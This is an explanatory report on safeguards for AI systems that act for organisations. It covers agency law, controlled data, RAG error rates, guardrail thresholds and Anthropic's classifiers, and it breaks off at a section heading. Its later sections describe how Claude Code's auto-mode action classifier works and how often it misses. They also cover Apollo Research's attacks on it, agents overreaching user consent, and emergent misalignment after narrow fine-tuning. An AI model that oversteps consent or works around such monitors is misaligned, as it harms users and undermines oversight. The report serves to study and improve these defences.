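# Human approval, controlled data and guardrails as safeguards for AI representatives

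## What is an AI representative, and what are the three safeguards?

An AI representative is an AI system that speaks to or deals with other people on behalf of an organisation or a person. Examples include chatbots that answer customers on shopping websites; GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions about government services; a system in Utah that renews prescriptions under a pilot scheme; digital doubles that speak for individual politicians; and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a wrong answer, for which a tribunal held the airline responsible.

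Organisations usually practise supervised delegation, in which an AI representative has authority to act within stated limits and people check some or all of what it does. To keep it within those limits, organisations restrict the data it learns from or draws on, add automatic checks called guardrails, and have people approve or review its work.

### Principal, representative and third party

A representative speaks or acts on behalf of a principal, which is an organisation or a person. The third party is the customer, citizen or patient who deals with the representative and may rely on what it says.

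This three-way relationship is covered by the law of agency, the rules about people who act for others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from an Australian court's definition of agency as an "authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. For example, if a shop assistant agrees to a refund, the shop owes it if the assistant had actual authority, either because the manager expressly gave it or because it goes with the job. Even without actual authority, the shop may owe the refund under the doctrine of ostensible authority, if the shop's own words or conduct presented the assistant as having authority and the customer reasonably relied on this.

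A chat window on a shop's own returns page, under the shop's logo, looks much like conduct of that kind. How far the doctrine applies to software is unsettled, because a chatbot is not a legal person, but this uncertainty does little to protect the principal. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

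Another reason principals cannot simply reuse their arrangements for staff is that a human agent has something to lose. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on a courier but spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the other $50. Software has no money and is not deterred by penalties, so the principal has to build in restraints beforehand. Riedl and Desai also point out that computer science has mostly modelled two parties, the user and the system, and has neglected the third party, who is central to the law.

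### How a representative differs from a private assistant

Somebody who asks a private assistant for a travel itinerary reads it, judges it and can throw it away. Riedl and Desai think this reduces the harm a text-only system can do, since a person has to interpret the output and act on it before anything happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chat providers tell users to verify important information and AI agents ask users for permission as they work, so the user and the overseer are largely the same person.

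A customer who reads an AI representative's answer does not know the shop's internal rules, and so has no good way of telling whether the answer is right. The shop's staff know the rules, but most answers go out without any of them looking. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make the same distinction between those who delegate authority to a system and those who are affected by it without having delegated anything. They argue that the people affected need their own channels for receiving notice, contesting an outcome and getting a remedy.

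The same software can act as an assistant or a representative. A shopping bot is an assistant when it recommends eggs privately to its user, and a representative when it buys them from a seller on the user's behalf. Riedl and Desai mention a real bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees and taxes. The user was the principal in that transaction, and the grocer was the third party.

### The three safeguards, by when they act

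Controlled data is a restricted, approved body of material that the organisation trains the system on, or that the system answers from. It therefore has its effect before the conversation starts and while the system is forming an answer. A guardrail is an automatic check outside the main model that can block or change a request, an answer or an action. It acts within seconds on each exchange. People can either approve an answer or action before it takes effect or review it afterwards. An approval step is a point at which the system must stop until a person says yes.

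IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, uses three similar safeguards: access controls, guardrails and human approvals. Its access controls are broader than controlled data because they cover what a system may change as well as what it may see. This difference matters a lot if a representative can pay out money, but hardly at all if it only answers questions.

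### One refund request

An invented shop normally accepts returns within 30 days, but customers may return anything bought in November or December until the end of January. On 10 January a customer writes to the shop's representative. She bought a coat for £120 on 25 November, the zip has broken, and she wants her money back. The ordinary period has passed, since she bought the coat 46 days ago, but the holiday rule still applies, so the right answer is a refund of £120. The broken zip may also give her rights under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, whatever the shop's policy allows.

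**Controlled data.** The shop has given its representative the returns policy, a summary of consumer law and read access to the order records. This makes the representative much less likely to give the customer another retailer's policy or an inaccurate one drawn from the model's training. It doesn't fix gaps in the documents. If nobody added the holiday extension, the representative will accurately quote the incomplete policy and refuse the refund. Even if the extension is there, the model can still apply the wrong rule to the facts. The Competition and Markets Authority's refund example describes almost the same fault, with an agent that does not always take the extended returns policy into account.

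One **guardrail** scans the customer's message for text that tries to override the representative's instructions. Another is a few lines of code in the payment system that block any refund larger than the price paid, and any second refund on the same order. For riskier actions, IMDA prefers fixed rules like this to an instruction in the model's prompt, because the system then cannot make the forbidden payment. The payment rule will stop a £1,200 refund for a £120 coat, but not a £120 refund to someone who has no right to one, because the amount doesn't exceed the price. It also won't stop the representative from wrongly refusing a refund, because it only checks payments.

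**People.** The shop requires approval for refunds above £100, so this one goes to an employee, who sees a short summary and a proposed refund and can approve it, edit it or refer it to a colleague. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a 2026 blog post, describes the same three options at a university's student support desk and explains how little protection they may offer. The system has already selected the facts before the case reaches the employee. If the summary reads "46 days, outside returns period" and leaves out the zip and the holiday rule, a conscientious employee will turn the customer down. An employee who sees the original message and the order date has a fair chance of deciding correctly.

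But suppose the representative had wrongly decided to refuse. The shop requires an employee's approval for payments, not refusals, so the case would never reach the employee. The refusal would pass both the second and third safeguards, because the shop designed them to protect its own money. A later review might still find the mistake. The Competition and Markets Authority recommends that somebody with suitable experience regularly read exchanges with customers and check that decisions reflect what each customer asked for. The shop can use such a review to correct the representative for future customers, but it helps this customer only if the shop goes back to her.

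The shop also has to hold back the message, not just the money, until an employee approves the refund. If the representative writes "your refund is on its way" before then, the employee still controls the payment, but the customer already has the promise. Zhu and Cai call asking a person after an irreversible act notification, as opposed to control. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval, along with making payments and permanently deleting data. Sending communications matters most for a representative, since much of its work consists of writing to people who may rely on what it tells them.

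Some requests should be escalated, which means the representative hands the case to a person. For example, if the customer and the shop disagree about whether the zip was faulty or worn out, the representative passes the conversation to an employee, who handles the case from then on. At an approval step, by contrast, the system keeps the case and waits for approval.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

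The usual phrase for all of this, "human in the loop", is too loose to be much use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates three positions a person can occupy, each with its own typical weakness.

| Position | What the person does | At the shop | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action before it happens | An employee approves every refund before the money leaves | Under a heavy load, approval turns into rubber-stamping |
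| On the loop | Watches, and steps in when something looks wrong | An employee follows a live list of refunds and halts a suspicious one | Attention fades, and frequent alerts wear people out |
| Over the loop | Sets limits and reviews overall results | A manager sets the £100 threshold and studies the monthly refund figures | Harm to an individual customer comes to light late |

Other writers divide human oversight differently. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, an earlier guide from Singapore's data protection commission, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" to mean the same thing. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), about software that writes programs, includes "out of the loop", where the agent works alone with occasional guidance. IMDA has four levels, from a person who approves every action to one who at most audits the record later. So when an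 organisation says it keeps a human in the loop, it is worth asking what that person sees, and whether they see it before or after the third party does.

The in-the-loop position may be the safest at low volumes, but it becomes impractical when there are too many decisions for people to review. PDPC gives the example of Grab, a ride-hailing company that had to make more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for staff to review one by one. Grab judged that a poor allocation did little harm and left people out of the individual decisions. The position also affects which mistakes a person can catch. Zhu and Cai note that somebody who approves a general plan cannot spot a wrong detail in its execution, while somebody who sees every step may overlook the important one among hundreds. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the positions according to what is at stake. The invented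 shop does this in a small way, with an employee in the loop above £100 and a manager over the loop for everything else.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Any check, automatic or human, can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it stops.

Suppose the shop's representative proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, and 50 of them are bad because the customer has no right to the money. A guardrail stops 40 of the 50 and lets 10 through, so its miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. It also stops 19 of the 950 good refunds, a false alarm rate of 2%. Reporting the 10 missed refunds as a share of all 1,000 would make the guardrail look better, because the resulting 1% hides the fact that it missed a fifth of the bad ones.

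A low false alarm rate can also be misleading. Of the 59 refunds that this guardrail stops, 19 are good, which is nearly a third. If the shop makes the guardrail stricter, it might stop 47 of the 50 bad refunds and 95 of the good ones. The miss rate would fall to 6%, but the false alarm rate would rise to 10%, and employees would have to review 142 stopped refunds, two thirds of them good.

Neither setting is correct in itself. PDPC describes Suade Labs, a company whose software helps banks with regulatory reporting. Suade generally tuned its model to prefer false positives (false alarms) to false negatives (misses), then learned that some users wanted the opposite, and kept people involved so that they could adjust the balance. Suade's users could at least ask for a different balance, whereas in the refund case the shop chooses the setting. A miss costs the shop £120, and a false alarm delays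 or denies an honest customer's refund.

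## How does controlling the data limit what a representative says?

An organisation that describes its representative as "trained on our own data" may mean one of three things. The model's developer may have filtered the text from which the model first learned. The organisation may have fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of approved examples. Or the system may use an ordinary model with no further training and look up passages in an approved collection for it to answer from.

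Almost every representative starts from a general model that a developer has trained on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the model its command of language and a lot of patchy knowledge about benefits, taxes and shops. An organisation then adds its own data to what the model has already learned.

### What general models answer from memory

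In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) measured how well general models answer questions about British government services without an approved collection to draw on. The team, led from the Open Data Institute (ODI) in London, copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a model use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers, imitating the way people ask for advice on Reddit. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models answered only 500, all without a search tool.

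Another model split each answer into single claims and compared them with the reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that the reference supports and the share of reference facts that the answer covers. For example, if the reference contains five facts and an answer makes ten claims, five of which state those facts, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.67.

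Mean scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and medians from 0.86 to 0.96. The means are lower because most answers were good but a minority were very bad. The Open Data Institute published some of the bad answers. In one, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In another, Qwen3-32B suggested the Sure Start Maternity Grant to a pregnant woman in Scotland, where it isn't available. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of questions, so people would seldom have had any warning.

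The scores may be too high. Claude-4.5-Haiku, which scored highest, made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. It could have averaged 0.87 only if the judging model marked more than three quarters of its claims as supported by that much shorter text. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but Majithia and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed well with those of people who checked a sample.

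### Filtering what a model first learns from

Developers can keep unwanted material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, and more than 91% passed and needed no further review. They could then use a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and compared them.

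Like any other check, filters miss some unwanted text and flag some harmless text. In the last phase of training, the list of terms alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5%, keeping nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

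The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, the models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. A later paper, *DETER* (2026), tests whether developers can use the discarded text during pretraining to make a model harder to train on that subject later.

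But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. This is a weakness if the aim is to keep a determined user from getting information on a subject. It is also useful for a representative, because the model can answer from a passage about something it never learned.

A shop can't filter the pretraining data of a model it rents, and would gain little if it could. The bad answers the ODI reported came from gaps and confusion in what the models had learned about legitimate subjects, and removing more text would not have corrected them.

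### Fine-tuning on approved examples

Fine-tuning needs much less data and computing power than pretraining, so an organisation can do it itself or pay a supplier to. Staff collect questions with approved answers, perhaps 2,000 past exchanges in which an employee handled a return correctly. Software processes these examples and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, making the approved wording slightly more probable each time. A method called LoRA uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Staff then test the model on examples they kept out of the training data.

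Fine-tuning on controlled data mainly changes the tone, length and layout of the model's answers, and when it offers to pass a customer to a person. It removes very little of what the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more training can revive them. A model fine-tuned on one shop's answers still contains whatever it picked up about other shops.

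Fine-tuning is also a clumsy way to store a rule. After training on 2,000 examples that mention 30 days, the model will tend to write "30 days". If the shop shortens the period to 28, the model will still tend to write "30 days" until somebody retrains it. Examples of good answers also don't reliably make a model more accurate about things the examples leave out. When Majithia and colleagues put three sample exchanges in the prompt, a far lighter measure than fine-tuning, mean scores fell for six models and rose for five.

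### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which even small amounts of harmless training data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found something more surprising. When they fine-tuned models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, the models also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code. This effect is now known as emergent misalignment.

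*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of the model's answers rated as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was much greater on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the training brings out tendencies the model already had, though a correlation doesn't prove it. They also tried different training schedules, but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without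 the wider damage.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes comparing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reporting coherence and refusals as well as misalignment.

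The best-measured remedy here works only partly. In the financial experiment, the researchers steered the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. One version of the method cut the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%, and another cut it to 20.8%.

These experiments used flawed training data, so they don't show that a shop would get the same result from correct answers about returns. The danger for the shop is a flaw that nobody noticed when approving the examples, such as sales conversations in which staff pushed insurance on customers who had no use for it. Tampering is also a risk, since anyone who can alter the examples can influence what the model learns. Before using a fine-tuned model, the shop should compare it with the original on many questions about subjects outside the training set, because an uneven effect is easy to miss with only a few.

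### Answering from a restricted collection

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, leaves the model's weights alone and controls what it reads before each answer. GOV.UK Chat uses it to answer from gov.uk pages. A basic system works like this:

1. Software splits each approved page into passages, often a paragraph or two long.
2. A second model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
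3. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by how close they are to it. A common measure is cosine similarity: the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. The software inserts the top few passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them.
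5. The model writes an answer.
6. The system adds a citation, usually a link to the page that the passages came from.

Suppose a customer writes to the invented shop: "Can I bring back the silver studs I bought in your store last week? I haven't worn them." The shop's returns page contains the answer. The software has split the page into four passages and inserts the top three.

| Rank | Passage on the returns page | Similarity | Inserted? |
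|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can return unworn items within 30 days for a full refund. | 0.81 | Yes |
| 2 | Bring your receipt to any of our stores. | 0.72 | Yes |
| 3 | We refund the card you paid with. | 0.64 | Yes |
| 4 | For hygiene reasons we cannot take back pierced jewellery unless it is faulty. | 0.59 | No |

The model replies that the customer can return the studs within 30 days, and the system cites the returns page. The answer is wrong, although the page is the right one and the quoted rule is genuine. The exception was in the fourth passage, which looked less relevant than a sentence about receipts because it uses the term "pierced jewellery" instead of "studs". If the customer checks the link, she will probably read the first rule, stop there and learn about the exception only at the till.

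This happens often in law. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 questions that members of the public put to South Korea's fire agency. One person asked how to measure a floor with an open corridor to find out whether it counted as "windowless" under the fire rules. The search found the fire decree that defines a windowless floor, but that decree leaves the measurement method to a building decree whose wording has little in common with the question.

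Chae and colleagues added a step that follows each passage's citations to the provisions it mentions. The share of relevant provisions that appeared in the first ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with one search model and from 53.8% to 54.7% with a better one, so nearly half were still missing.

Another approach is to search more than once. The basic system retrieves everything in one search, so it never looks for a fact whose importance only becomes clear halfway through. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) tested a system that keeps a list of the sub-questions it hasn't answered. On a set of questions that require several facts, failures due to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but the system more often settled on an answer too early or gave none.

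The shop's returns policy is short, so it would be simpler to skip the ranking and insert the whole policy every time, or to write the jewellery exception into the same paragraph as the 30-day rule.

### When the right passage arrives and the answer is still wrong

Inserting the exception doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives an example from technical support. The retrieved article states that users must install a software update before a firmware patch, but the model recommends the patch straight away.

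*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 11 models, using 240 tasks in fields such as tax and procurement, with the rules and facts spread over many files. A wrong final answer scored zero, and a right one scored up to 100 depending on the reasoning. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, averaged 55, and only 60 when it was given the correct rules in advance. In more than half of its failures on the full task, it had the relevant evidence available but chose the wrong rules.

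The average score across all models fell from 76.5 on tasks with three rules or fewer to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. This is mildly reassuring for a shop with a short returns policy, but less so for a benefits office with many rules. The subject also matters. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on tax and 27 on procurement, even though the tax tasks involved more rules on average. Yuan and colleagues did not test any Claude model, or GPT-6-Astra, which they used to build the tasks.

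Restricting the collection controls which passages the model receives, but it doesn't fully control what the model writes. Even when instructed to answer only from those passages, the model can still draw on what it learned in pretraining. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists reliance on this internal knowledge as a type of error, along with leaving out critical details and answering when the collection doesn't contain an answer.

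### Error rates in legal research tools

Some of the most detailed measurements of retrieval come from legal research, where the collections are large and experts can check the answers. Most legal research tools assist lawyers and do not represent anyone, but they also have to answer from an approved collection. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that vendors had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and its researchers tested the claim. In their study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Retrieval reduced invented or wrongly supported answers compared with GPT-4 on its own, but each tool still gave them at least 17% of the time.

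In a newer Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) also found frequent errors in the two companies' tools. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law and compared the answers with tables that government lawyers had spent months compiling. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw AI 58%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%, and an ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study scored 66%. The two Stanford studies set different tasks, so they don't show whether the products improved in between.

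Many of Westlaw's errors resemble the jewellery mistake, in that it treats a related passage as the rule that decides the case. When asked whether states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefit, it wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases relying on laws about child support.

Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and it scored 83%. STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage before a model reads it, much like moving the jewellery exception next to the 30-day rule. The result suggests that preparing documents well can improve accuracy a lot. When the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors by hand, many turned out to be omissions by the government lawyers, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores in the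 same way, so 83% is the fair figure to compare with those scores.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, got a more favourable result in its *VLAIR* report. Lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 American legal questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate. The specialist products scored six points higher for source quality, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information. On this evidence, a restricted collection improves citations but not necessarily accuracy. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part, and vendors could withdraw before publication.

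The choice of model and search method greatly affects how often answers contain unsupported claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) paired four models with two search methods and tested them on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the combination and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, usually only one. On data protection, replacing keyword search with vector search raised the rate for GPT-5 from 20% to 36%, but lowered it for GPT-4 from 31% to 20%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that newer models are not always better. An organisation therefore has to test the combination it intends to use, and test it again when the supplier changes the model.

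Das and colleagues also asked questions that contained a false assumption, such as how data protection law requires companies to file their assessments in a public register, which it doesn't. For a set of these questions written by a legal expert, between 7% and 55% of the answers contained an unsupported claim. Customers often make such assumptions ("as I've got 60 days to return this, where do I send it?"), and a representative that accepts one has in effect confirmed it on the shop's behalf.

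### Which practice fits which purpose

Filtering training data is for developers who want to keep a dangerous subject out of a model, especially one that other people can download and retrain. An organisation choosing a model might ask whether the developer filtered the data, but filtering won't make the model's answers about refunds more accurate.

Fine-tuning is suited to teaching a consistent style, so it might help a representative that has to sound like a particular person, such as the AI version of the British MP Mark Sewards, or one that must always set out its answers in the same way. Prices, deadlines and eligibility rules belong instead in a collection of pages that the system searches, where staff can correct a rule by editing a page and customers can check it by following the link.

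Combining fine-tuning with retrieval takes some care. Chae and colleagues found that models adapted to a legal field were more likely to invent an answer when the retrieved passages lacked a key provision. A representative should admit that it doesn't know in that situation, so a shop that fine-tunes its model for tone should repeat its retrieval tests afterwards and include questions that its documents don't answer.

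It would make sense for the invented shop to start with retrieval, or insert the whole returns policy, and to keep each exception beside its rule. It could leave fine-tuning until written instructions fail to fix a problem with the tone of the answers. Ordinary code should count the days since a purchase.

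## How do guardrails work, and what do they miss?

Well-prepared documents make wrong answers rarer, but they can't stop a representative from sending a bad answer or paying out money that the shop doesn't owe. Organisations add guardrails to catch some of these errors as they happen. Some guardrails are a few lines of ordinary code, while others are AI models, which miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

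### The checks a request passes through

Suppose a customer writes to the invented shop: "The kettle I bought last week leaks. Please refund the £35, and tell me whether I can sue the manufacturer."

The first guardrail, usually a classifier, checks the question before the main model receives it. The shop might set it to send requests for legal advice to an employee and block messages that try to override the representative's instructions. If it can only pass or block a whole message, it will hold up this customer's refund along with her legal question. It also can't catch a bad answer to a harmless question, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

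The software then adds the message to the shop's prompt, which contains rules such as "Do not give legal advice". These rules influence the model, often strongly, but nothing outside the model enforces them, so they aren't guardrails by the definition used here.

After the model drafts an answer, another guardrail can compare the draft with the retrieved passages or look for content that the shop has forbidden. If the draft fails, the software can send a standard message instead or have the model try again. The customer has to wait if the software checks the whole draft before showing it to her. The software can avoid this wait by checking the answer as the model writes it, but she may then read part of a bad answer before the software stops it.

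If the model proposes an action, such as a £35 refund on an order, another guardrail can check it before the payment system carries it out. This guardrail may be a second model that reads the conversation and judges whether the shop has authorised the refund.

The last guardrails are fixed limits in code, like the payment rule that blocks any refund above the price paid. Another rule could stop all refunds for the day once the total reaches £2,000. The shop can also give the representative a login with few powers. If that login allows payments only to the card used to pay for the order, the representative can't send money anywhere else, whatever the model writes.

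Software enforces all of these except the rules in the prompt, but a fixed limit offers more certainty than a classifier. If the shop caps refunds at the price paid, anybody can read the rule and test it. Software also reliably carries out a classifier's decision to block a refund, but the decision itself is a model's estimate. Fixed limits only work for rules that a programmer can state exactly, so they can't decide whether a kettle leaks because of a fault or because somebody dropped it. The shop should put every rule it can into code and use classifiers for the rest.

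### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually gives each exchange a score, and the software stops any exchange that scores above a threshold the organisation chooses. Suppose the shop has 10,000 exchanges in a month, 50 of them out of bounds. At a moderate threshold, the filter catches 90% of the 50, which is 45, and wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,950, which is about 100. It flags about 145 exchanges in total, and fewer than a third of them are out of bounds.

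| Threshold | Out-of-bounds exchanges caught | Good exchanges stopped | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35 of 50 (70%) | about 20 (0.2%) | 55 | 64% |
| Middling | 45 of 50 (90%) | about 100 (1%) | 145 | 31% |
| Strict | 49 of 50 (98%) | about 498 (5%) | 547 | 9% |

The strict setting catches four more bad exchanges than the middle setting, but it also stops about 400 more good ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad exchange means a wrong dose of medicine, but may not be if it means an off-topic joke.

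The share of flags that are right also depends on how common bad exchanges are. If *p* is the share of exchanges that are out of bounds, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. With only 5 bad exchanges in 10,000 instead of 50, the middling filter would still stop about 100 good ones, and only about 4% of its flags would be right. A supplier can measure *m* and *f* in advance, but *p* depends on the shop's own customers, so the shop has to find it out itself.

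Many systems ease the trade-off between false alarms and misses by using two checks in a row. The first uses little compute and flags anything that might be bad, and a slower, more accurate one rechecks what the first flagged. The software stops an exchange only if both checks flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets more bad exchanges through.

### What classifiers cost

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed information about the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers. These guardrails stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution.

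The first version checked questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both costs. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its question, which made the guardrail harder to get round but about 50% more expensive to run. It then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. Together with newer models and other savings, this cut the running cost to less than a fifth.

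In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computing. The whole system used about a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, or 500 wrongful refusals per million, compared with 3,800 at the old rate.

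A shop shouldn't expect figures this good. Questions about making nerve agents are so unlike ordinary conversation that a classifier can catch most of them without blocking much else. But a refund request that breaks the returns policy may have exactly the same wording as one that complies with it. A shop that rents a model also usually can't access the internal numbers that a probe needs, so it would have to pay for a separate classifier.

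### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The best-documented checker of actions is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve most commands. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides instead. Claude Code works for its user and doesn't deal with customers, but its classifier has to check whether the principal authorised an action, as a shop's checker would. Auto mode is now very widely used, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

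Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the classifier checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching, go ahead without a check. So do actions the user's settings allow, unless a setting is so broad that it would allow almost any command. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, on the reasoning that programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. The classifier checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

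The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. The software removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile text from outside. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions when the explanations and results were left in. But without them, the classifier lacks some facts. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

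The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. It compares the action with more than 20 rules against things like deleting data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and interfering with other people's work. It then considers a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user asked for the action.

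A clear request from the user can therefore justify many actions that the rules would otherwise block, but some actions stay forbidden even then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls these hard denies. The main one blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. Unlike a spending cap, though, a hard deny depends on a classifier to detect the forbidden action, and the classifier can miss it.

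When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. After a false alarm, it usually needs only one more attempt to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

### Anthropic's figures and the Apollo test

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

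| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

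In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

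Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks testing auto mode with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and destinations involved. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

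The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and withheld attacks combined. The withheld attacks are the better evidence, since Anthropic had worked from the shared ones. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, and it gives no false alarm rate for the improved version, so whether false alarms increased is unknown. The same announcement includes an experiment on 1,053 paid testers that compares auto mode with human approval, which belongs with the evidence on approvers.

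The classifier missed fewer deliberate attacks than cases of well-meant overreach. One likely reason is that sending passwords to a stranger looks wrong whatever the user said, but to judge whether deleting an old file is wrong, the classifier has to work out whether the user wanted it deleted.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

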